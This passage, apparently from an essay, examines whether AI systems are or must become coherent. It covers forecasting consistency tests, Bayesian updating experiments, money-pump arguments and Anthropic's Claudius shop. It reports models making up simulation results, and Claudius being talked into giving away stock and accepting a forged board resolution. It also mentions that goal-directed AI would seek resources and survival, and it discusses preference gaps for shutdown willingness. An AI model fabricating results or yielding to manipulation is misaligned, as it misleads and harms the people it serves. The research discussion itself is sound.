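The correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found might suggest that making a model coherent would make it more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already tested this on older models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used ten checks, each covering one logical relation. One check compares a statement with its negation. Another tests whether the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of P and Q.

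Their exploiter trades with an automated market maker that adjusts its prices as people buy, so the model loses more for errors near 0% or 100%. If a model gives a statement 50% and its negation 60%, the violation scores 0.010. If it gives them 89% and 1%, the total is also off by 10 points, but the violation scores 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would put both at 5 cents per dollar. Their method also finds violations that involve many events together, which a fixed list of checks can miss.

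On more than half of the negation pairs, the forecasts of OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, were at least as inconsistent as those in the 50-and-60 example. Models with fewer violations generally forecast better. The correlation between violations and the Brier score was 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities in one set of questions, but −0.36 for negation in another. Paleka and colleagues note that some of the overall correlation may arise simply because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

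They then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to make them more consistent. This reduced the violations they were correcting, but it didn't reliably reduce other violations or make the forecasts more accurate.

This is compatible with Dragonevskiy's proof, which extends a 2009 result, that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error whatever happens. The guarantee covers only the total, so the error on a single question can still rise. For example, moving Agent A's 60% for rain and 60% for no rain to 50% each reduces the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not it rains. But if it rains, the squared error on the rain question alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so a forecaster who cares mainly about that question can end up worse off.

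Dragonevskiy's results with this kind of correction were mixed. It raised accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61%, but lowered accuracy on differently worded questions from 50% to 47%. When two answers disagree, at least one must change, but logic alone doesn't determine which is closer to the truth.

### The cost of updating badly

A model can also lose something without an exploiter if it responds badly to evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. They told each model how common eight types of protein were and what results each type would produce in various experiments. The model then chose up to six experiments, one at a time, and updated its probabilities after each result. They compared each model with a program that used Bayes' rule both to update and to choose experiments.

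By the end, models that had to answer immediately gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian program did. Recent models did far better when they could reason in writing first, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

A harder version of the task had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a computer simulation but couldn't run one, and models in this position sometimes made up results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program. Much of the poor updating in these tests therefore came from a lack of time or tools.

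These experiments can't separate the harm caused by incoherence from the harm caused by inaccuracy, because a model that failed to use the probabilities it had been given was usually wrong as well. Reason and colleagues did separate them, mostly using statistical models and small neural networks instead of language models. Their D/(1 + D) bound describes what an exploiter could take, but their experiments examine how incoherence harms a model that nobody is trading against.

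They had each model generate hypothetical new data and update on it many times, then measured the shift from its current prediction to its average updated prediction. Their "incoherence ratio" is the square of this shift divided by the variance of the updated predictions. A ratio of 1 means that the consistent shift contributes as much to a typical update as the data does.

Reason and colleagues then let the models choose which data to collect next. Two standard formulas for estimating how much a model would learn from new data always agree if the model is coherent. For the eight approximate models in one experiment, the two formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, and one of them gave worse results on average.

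Incoherence therefore changed what the models did, but it didn't predict how much each change would increase the error in their later predictions. That depended mainly on how accurate the model already was. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet a disagreement between the formulas increased the error nearly nine times as much in one as in the other.

The harm also depended on how the model used its beliefs. In a simpler experiment, an incoherent model using one formula chose worse data than it would have by picking at random. With the other formula, the same model did almost as well as one that followed Bayes' rule exactly. A designer who knows that a model is incoherent may be able to avoid most of the harm without correcting its beliefs.

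### Preferences and money pumps

There is less evidence on whether language models have preferences that a money pump could exploit. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices originally designed for people. The models' preferences were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions with extra training for conversation or following instructions.

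*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises several other tests. Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models often violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but much less when they reasoned for longer. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed that language models' inconsistent preferences allow money pumps, just as their inconsistent probabilities allow Dutch books.

Other researchers look for inconsistencies in how a model spends a budget. Suppose a shopper has $5 a day. On Monday apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and the shopper buys two apples and one orange. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys one apple and two oranges. Each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $4. Monday's choice suggests the shopper would pay up to a dollar to swap Tuesday's basket for Monday's, and Tuesday's choice suggests they would pay up to a dollar to swap back.

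This shopper scores 0.8 out of 1 on a common index of consistency, because the other basket cost 80% of the budget. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, better than people in similar experiments. Andrews points out that their tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so harder tests might reveal more violations. In another study he cites, telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist, made its choices considerably less consistent.

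A clear cycle in a model's stated preferences doesn't show that it would keep paying to trade around that cycle. That depends on whether the model acts on those preferences, remembers its earlier trades and detects the pattern.

### How AI shopkeepers lost money

Customers have taken money from real AI agents in simpler ways. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

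That autumn, journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested a newer version. According to their account, reprinted in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 in three weeks. The newspaper's staff also forged a board resolution, which both Claudius and its AI supervisor accepted.

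| What the agent did | Main cause | What the customer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Wrong belief: it quoted prices without research | Some idea of what the cubes were worth |
| Gave discounts and free goods to people who pressed for them | Persuasion | Willingness to ask |
| Agreed to end discounts, then offered them again within days | Inconsistency | Patience |
| Gave away a PlayStation and set all prices to zero | Persuasion | A good story |

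Claudius's return to offering discounts comes closest to the failures that money-pump arguments describe. An employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point, announced that it would drop discount codes, and soon went back to them. But nobody profited by trading against both of its positions. Customers gained from the discounts, and would have gained as much from a shopkeeper who always offered them.

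Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It missed a large and nearly certain profit, but nobody exploited it.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the changes largely eliminated weeks in which the shop lost money. The new tools and instructions mainly corrected wrong beliefs, since Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and was told to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

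Persuasion was harder to prevent. Anthropic added an AI chief executive to impose discipline, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training them to be helpful led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

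Employees also proposed trades that resemble those of a financial exploiter. One asked Claudius to fix the price of onions for January. The AI chief executive was ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the price rose, and the customer would pay the shop if it fell. The shop would have lost $60 at 80 cents a pound and gained $60 at 50 cents. The customer could expect a profit only by forecasting onion prices better than the agents did. The agents cancelled the deal after another employee told them that US law bans trading in onion futures.

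Other employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than the market price. To profit, they would have needed only a buyer willing to pay the market price immediately, not a forecast.

None of this shows that incoherence is harmless to a shopkeeper. Anthropic's employees and the journalists had no reason to construct a Dutch book when they could get things for free by asking. An agent that resisted persuasion and checked its prices might attract exploiters who look for subtler faults.

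An agent can also lose through weak bargaining, which is closest to persuasion. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of these, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, when the typical price was $12.

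This could have happened even if Haiku's prices were consistent with each other. The other agents talked it into worse prices. The employees didn't notice. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

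## Where would pressure on AI systems to be coherent come from?

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to become coherent even though current ones are not. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2007 and 2008 that an AI whose choices don't maximise expected utility has vulnerabilities that waste its resources, and that an AI able to improve itself would remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, developed the argument further. It needs three premises:

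- An agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory would accept a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off.
- Advanced AI systems won't be exploitable in this way.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The first two premises lead to the conclusion through a representation theorem. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains that such a theorem starts with assumptions about an agent's preferences and proves that an agent who meets them can be represented as maximising expected utility. The best-known example, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from the four axioms of expected utility theory.

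The first premise is too strong. Even *Money-Pump Arguments* has no pump that inflicts a sure loss on an agent whose only fault is violating continuity. A defender could drop the continuity axiom and accept a model that rules out less behaviour, keep it as a simplifying assumption, or argue that advanced AI will never pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit. But an AI that considers some outcome infinitely bad might be right, by its own standards, to make such payments. A swindler who promised to prevent the outcome for $100 might still get nothing, because the AI would take into account that the swindler might be lying and could probably find a better way to spend $100 on preventing it.

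### Is there a coherence theorem?

Elliott Thornley, who proposed using preference gaps to make AI systems willing to be shut down, denies that any theorem supports the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that a suitable utility function exists if the axioms hold, but it doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book theorem does concern losses, but it constrains only beliefs, and an agent with coherent beliefs can still have cyclic preferences.

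The nearest candidate is the complete class theorem, which grew out of Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1940s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible observation, and one policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

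Some of Thornley's critics use money pumps to justify those two assumptions, transitivity and completeness, and say that the combined argument is a coherence theorem. Thornley replies that the simple money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, which is less than transitivity requires, and that an agent can avoid the money pumps used to argue for completeness by never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down.

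Another critic offers a small theorem of the disputed kind. Suppose an agent states the most it would pay for every swap, using a negative number if it demands payment. If it would pay to swap A for B and B for C, and would then swap C for A without demanding payment, the three swaps return it to A with less money. To avoid this loss, the agent must demand payment for the last swap. Thornley accepts the proof but notes that it again rules out only cyclic preferences. The critic acknowledges that an agent with one price for every swap has no preference gaps to begin with.

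The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Neither thinks that avoiding losses is enough, without further assumptions, to prove that an agent maximises expected utility. At least one critic also agrees that these theorems can't show by themselves that AI is dangerous, because that also requires an argument that the system will have goals. Thornley allows that the most powerful agent people could build without understanding it well might turn out to be close to an expected-utility maximiser, but rejects the claim that money pumps would later push a powerful agent with preference gaps into becoming one. One critic thinks an agent with a single gap is almost an expected-utility maximiser, and Thornley answers that an agent with many gaps may behave very differently.

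### What would the prediction rule out?

If we know only that an AI maximises expected utility, we can't predict what it will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The professor who pays the dean $60 for three swaps might be maximising the utility of holding a different contract every hour. On that description, the professor's preferences aren't cyclic and the $60 isn't a loss, because it paid for variety. An observer can explain any other sequence of actions the same way, by assigning high utility to performing exactly those actions.

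Predicting an AI's behavior from expected utility theory requires limiting the utility functions it might have. Studies of how current training methods shape AI systems might suggest limits, and so might the idea that simple goals are easier to compute with. For instance, an AI whose goals covered long periods and large areas would probably seek resources and try to survive, because both help with nearly any such goal. But the prediction then depends largely on evidence about the AI's goals, and expected utility theory becomes one model to use alongside others, such as game theory.

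Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, has argued that coherence doesn't make an AI goal-directed, in the sense of consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that coherence arguments do imply at least some pressure toward being goal-directed. The strength of any such pressure depends on its source.

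### Deliberate exploiters

To money-pump an AI system, an exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have something to trade. Few people could do this to a system that reasons better than they do. Other AI systems might, especially if they could read its code or question thousands of copies of it. An exploiter with more computing power than the system could even make a Dutch book from a mathematical fact that the system hadn't yet worked out, even if the system's preferences were consistent with one another.

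Most exploiters have easier methods than taking advantage of incoherent preferences. Fraud, better information, bargaining power and threats all work on agents that satisfy every axiom. Customers of Anthropic's AI shopkeeper got free goods just by asking. A developer with limited time might protect a system better by teaching it to check prices and detect lies than by making its preferences coherent.

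Coherence also takes computation. If an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, no feasible computer can calculate expected utility exactly, or reliably act as if it had. The agent can group states together, or be coherent only in the situations it is most likely to meet, but some incoherence will remain. Greater intelligence may make the problem worse. People violate the axioms in many experiments, while many other animals come close to satisfying them, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

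An AI with cyclic preferences would also lose something, by its own standards, if it removed the cycle. Suppose an AI shares the professor's preferences and builds a successor that ranks the full professorship first, the associate professorship second and the assistant professorship last. The successor would pay to exchange the assistant professorship for the full one. The original AI prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, so it would see its successor as paying for a worse outcome.

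An AI has easier ways to avoid exploitation than becoming coherent. If it has paid to go round a cycle of trades, it can learn to refuse the swap that completes the cycle. It can also refuse to trade with strangers who propose odd sequences of offers, or widen the gap between its buying and selling prices. Each of these defences can stop an exploiter while leaving the AI's beliefs or preferences incoherent.

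Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose one director ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Z, X, Y, and a third ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards continue to vote, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. This is only weak evidence about AI, since outsiders seldom know how directors rank their options and have little chance to exploit the cycles through trade.

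### When a group gains from its exploiters

Hanson (2001) argues in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* that groups are exploitable in the same sense as incoherent individuals, and that they often benefit from being exploited. If two members of a group each prefer what the other owns, a middleman can arrange the exchange and keep part of the gain. Towns compete to attract businesses that "exploit" them in this way.

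A bookmaker can make a sure profit by selling a rain ticket to someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and a dry ticket to someone who thinks it is 40% likely. But if each ticket costs 55 cents and pays $1 when it wins, each buyer also expects to gain 5 cents.

Once middlemen have used up all such opportunities, the group deals with outsiders as if it were a single rational agent. Hanson concludes that avoiding exploitation can't be the main reason to be rational, because exploitation helps produce rationality. He suggests that people value consistency in individuals partly because it signals a good mind.

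The comparison is less convincing for a single agent with cyclic preferences. People who trade goods through a middleman end up with something they prefer, whereas the professor ends up with the original contract and less money. The comparison may fit a team of AI agents with different tasks and information better. Outsiders might make money from the team's disagreements while helping each member, and the team's owner would have to decide whether settling the disagreements internally was worth the cost.

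### What markets reward

Nau and McCardle (1991) argue in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* that people come to appear rational by adapting to markets. Arbitrageurs profit from anyone whose prices are inconsistent with each other, and the informal rules that survive then spread by something like natural selection.

Arbitrage acts on an agent's prices, though, which can differ from its beliefs. For small bets, the price of a ticket reflects both how likely the agent thinks the event is and how useful an extra dollar would be if it happened. Suppose Agent B correctly thinks rain is 50% likely, but loses income on wet days, so a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to it on those days. Multiplying each probability by the value of a dollar gives 0.75 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day. Dividing both by their total gives prices of 60 and 40 cents.

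B has been trading at these prices all along. An exploiter who sells it rain tickets at 60 cents makes an average of 10 cents on each, but B has made no mistake, because it wants the insurance. In a market with tickets on every event, trading continues until everyone's prices agree, even if their beliefs still differ. Nau and McCardle also reject the assumption that preferences are complete, and they allow an agent to have separate buying and selling prices. The pressure they describe can therefore make an agent's prices coherent without completing its preferences or correcting its beliefs.

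People with inaccurate beliefs can also lose wealth more slowly, by trading in markets. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, studied complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event. They proved that traders with less accurate beliefs eventually lose almost all their share of the wealth to those with more accurate ones, if everyone is equally patient and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

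The simplest case has two traders who both bet by the Kelly rule. Each day, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened and by the ratio of the fractions of their wealth that they saved. If rain is 50% likely, a trader who believes this gains about 2% a day on one who believes that rain is 60% likely. But if the accurate trader spends 5% of its wealth each day and the other spends only 1%, the mistaken trader gains about 4% a day from saving more. This outweighs its betting losses, so it ends up with nearly all the wealth.

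Blume and Easley showed that in incomplete markets, accurate traders can end up poorer than inaccurate ones even if everyone is equally patient. A trader who overestimates the return on the only available investment may save more as a result and become richer than one who estimates it correctly.

This kind of selection takes wealth from losing traders but doesn't change their beliefs. It would improve AI systems only if they traded on their own account for a long time, or if their owners replaced the ones that lost money. Even then, a coherent system that forecasts badly would lose money, while a slightly incoherent one that forecasts well might survive.

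### Training and selection by developers

Developers can create pressure to be coherent without a market, by scoring a system's answers and training it to do better. Suppose they ask for the probabilities of rain and of no rain, and add up the squared errors. Part of the average score is unavoidable because the weather is uncertain. The rest is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the true ones. This equals the squared distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent pair, plus the squared distance from that pair to the true probabilities.

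| Stated chances of rain and no rain | Extra error from incoherence | Extra error from inaccuracy, if the true chance of rain is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% (Agent A) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 50% and 50% (A's nearest coherent pair) | 0 | 0.08 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.18 |

Training on this score therefore penalizes both faults. In this example, the coherent forecaster in the last row scores worse than Agent A and would be under more pressure to change. The penalty for incoherence also depends on the developers asking both questions. If they never compare a system's answers to two versions of a question, a gap between the answers can persist no matter how long the system is trained, as Dragonevskiy proved for models that predict text.

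Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an online reference article, argues that any process strong enough to produce an advanced agent should remove losses that are easy to see and avoid. It describes an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley. The agent may notice that it is wasting money, or its programmers may notice and fix it. Neither needs to know any decision theory. On this view, people should be unable to predict any particular large incoherence in an advanced agent.

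This is a weaker claim than the second premise, because it allows for faults that people can't foresee. Suppose someone asks an AI how likely a difficult mathematical statement is to be true, and then asks about the same statement combined with a second one that suggests a proof. The AI may rate the combination as more likely than the statement alone, even though two statements together can't be more likely than either one. Removing every fault of this kind would take far too much computing power.

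Arbital also lists exceptions. A system may keep an incoherence that does it no harm. A training method might produce great ability but miss one type of fault that the system itself also tolerates. Developers might run a fixed program on enormous computing power and prevent it from modifying itself. The article therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail badly if advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

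### Waste without an adversary

Some defenders of the argument say the real problem is waste, and that exploiters only illustrate it. A bacterium can't sign contracts or accept bets, but if it uses energy inefficiently, it loses energy as heat and reproduces more slowly.

Suppose an AI manages two warehouses. It spends $30 to save an hour of work in one but refuses to spend $10 to save an hour in the other. If an hour matters equally in both, the same $30 could have saved three hours in the second warehouse. The AI loses two hours even though nobody has tried to exploit it. Refusing to trade doesn't help here, and requiring a wide margin before any exchange could increase the waste. But the AI loses only through inconsistencies in choices it faces, so this pressure need not make it coherent about anything else.

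Wrong beliefs also cause waste. If the agent that reads its barometer backwards takes an umbrella whenever it expects rain, it will have the umbrella on only 20% of wet days and carry it needlessly on 80% of dry ones. The agent's beliefs are coherent, but because it is wrong about what the readings mean, the opposite policy dominates its own, doing better in both wet and dry weather. The complete class theorem rules this out only if the agent knows how likely each observation is in each state of the world.

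Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* discusses an argument against cyclic preferences that involves neither an exploiter nor any trades. Someone with such preferences chooses once from all three options, and whichever they take, they would prefer one of the others. This may show that the preferences are irrational. But a professor choosing among three jobs in this way would still get a job and pay nothing, so there is no loss for training or competition to act on.

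An agent can also refuse a free gain, and competition may do less to prevent this. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives an example with two people, Alice and Bob, who each refuse any trade in which they lose something. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Accepting both offers would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob with the same number of mushrooms, but Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second.

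In the dialogue, Wentworth argues that systems controlling valuable resources tend to be hard to money-pump, because competitors would otherwise take those resources, but that no equally strong pressure makes them accept every free gain. The other speaker replies that intelligent people who wanted more peppers would accept both offers and share the proceeds, though he concedes that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

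Wentworth later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* explains how such a group could do better. John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a probability chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

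The contract replaces some of the pair's preference gaps with definite preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a single agent with similar gaps would have reason to bind itself in the same way, or a designer or training process might bind it instead. They acknowledge as weak points that John and David have to agree about which toppings people are likely to offer them, and that in the model they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

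The paper concludes that anyone who wants to use preference gaps to keep AI systems safe must find a way around this argument. Petersen's rule for choosing between plans may provide one, since an agent that follows it and knows what offers may come can take every sure gain and still keep some of its preference gaps.
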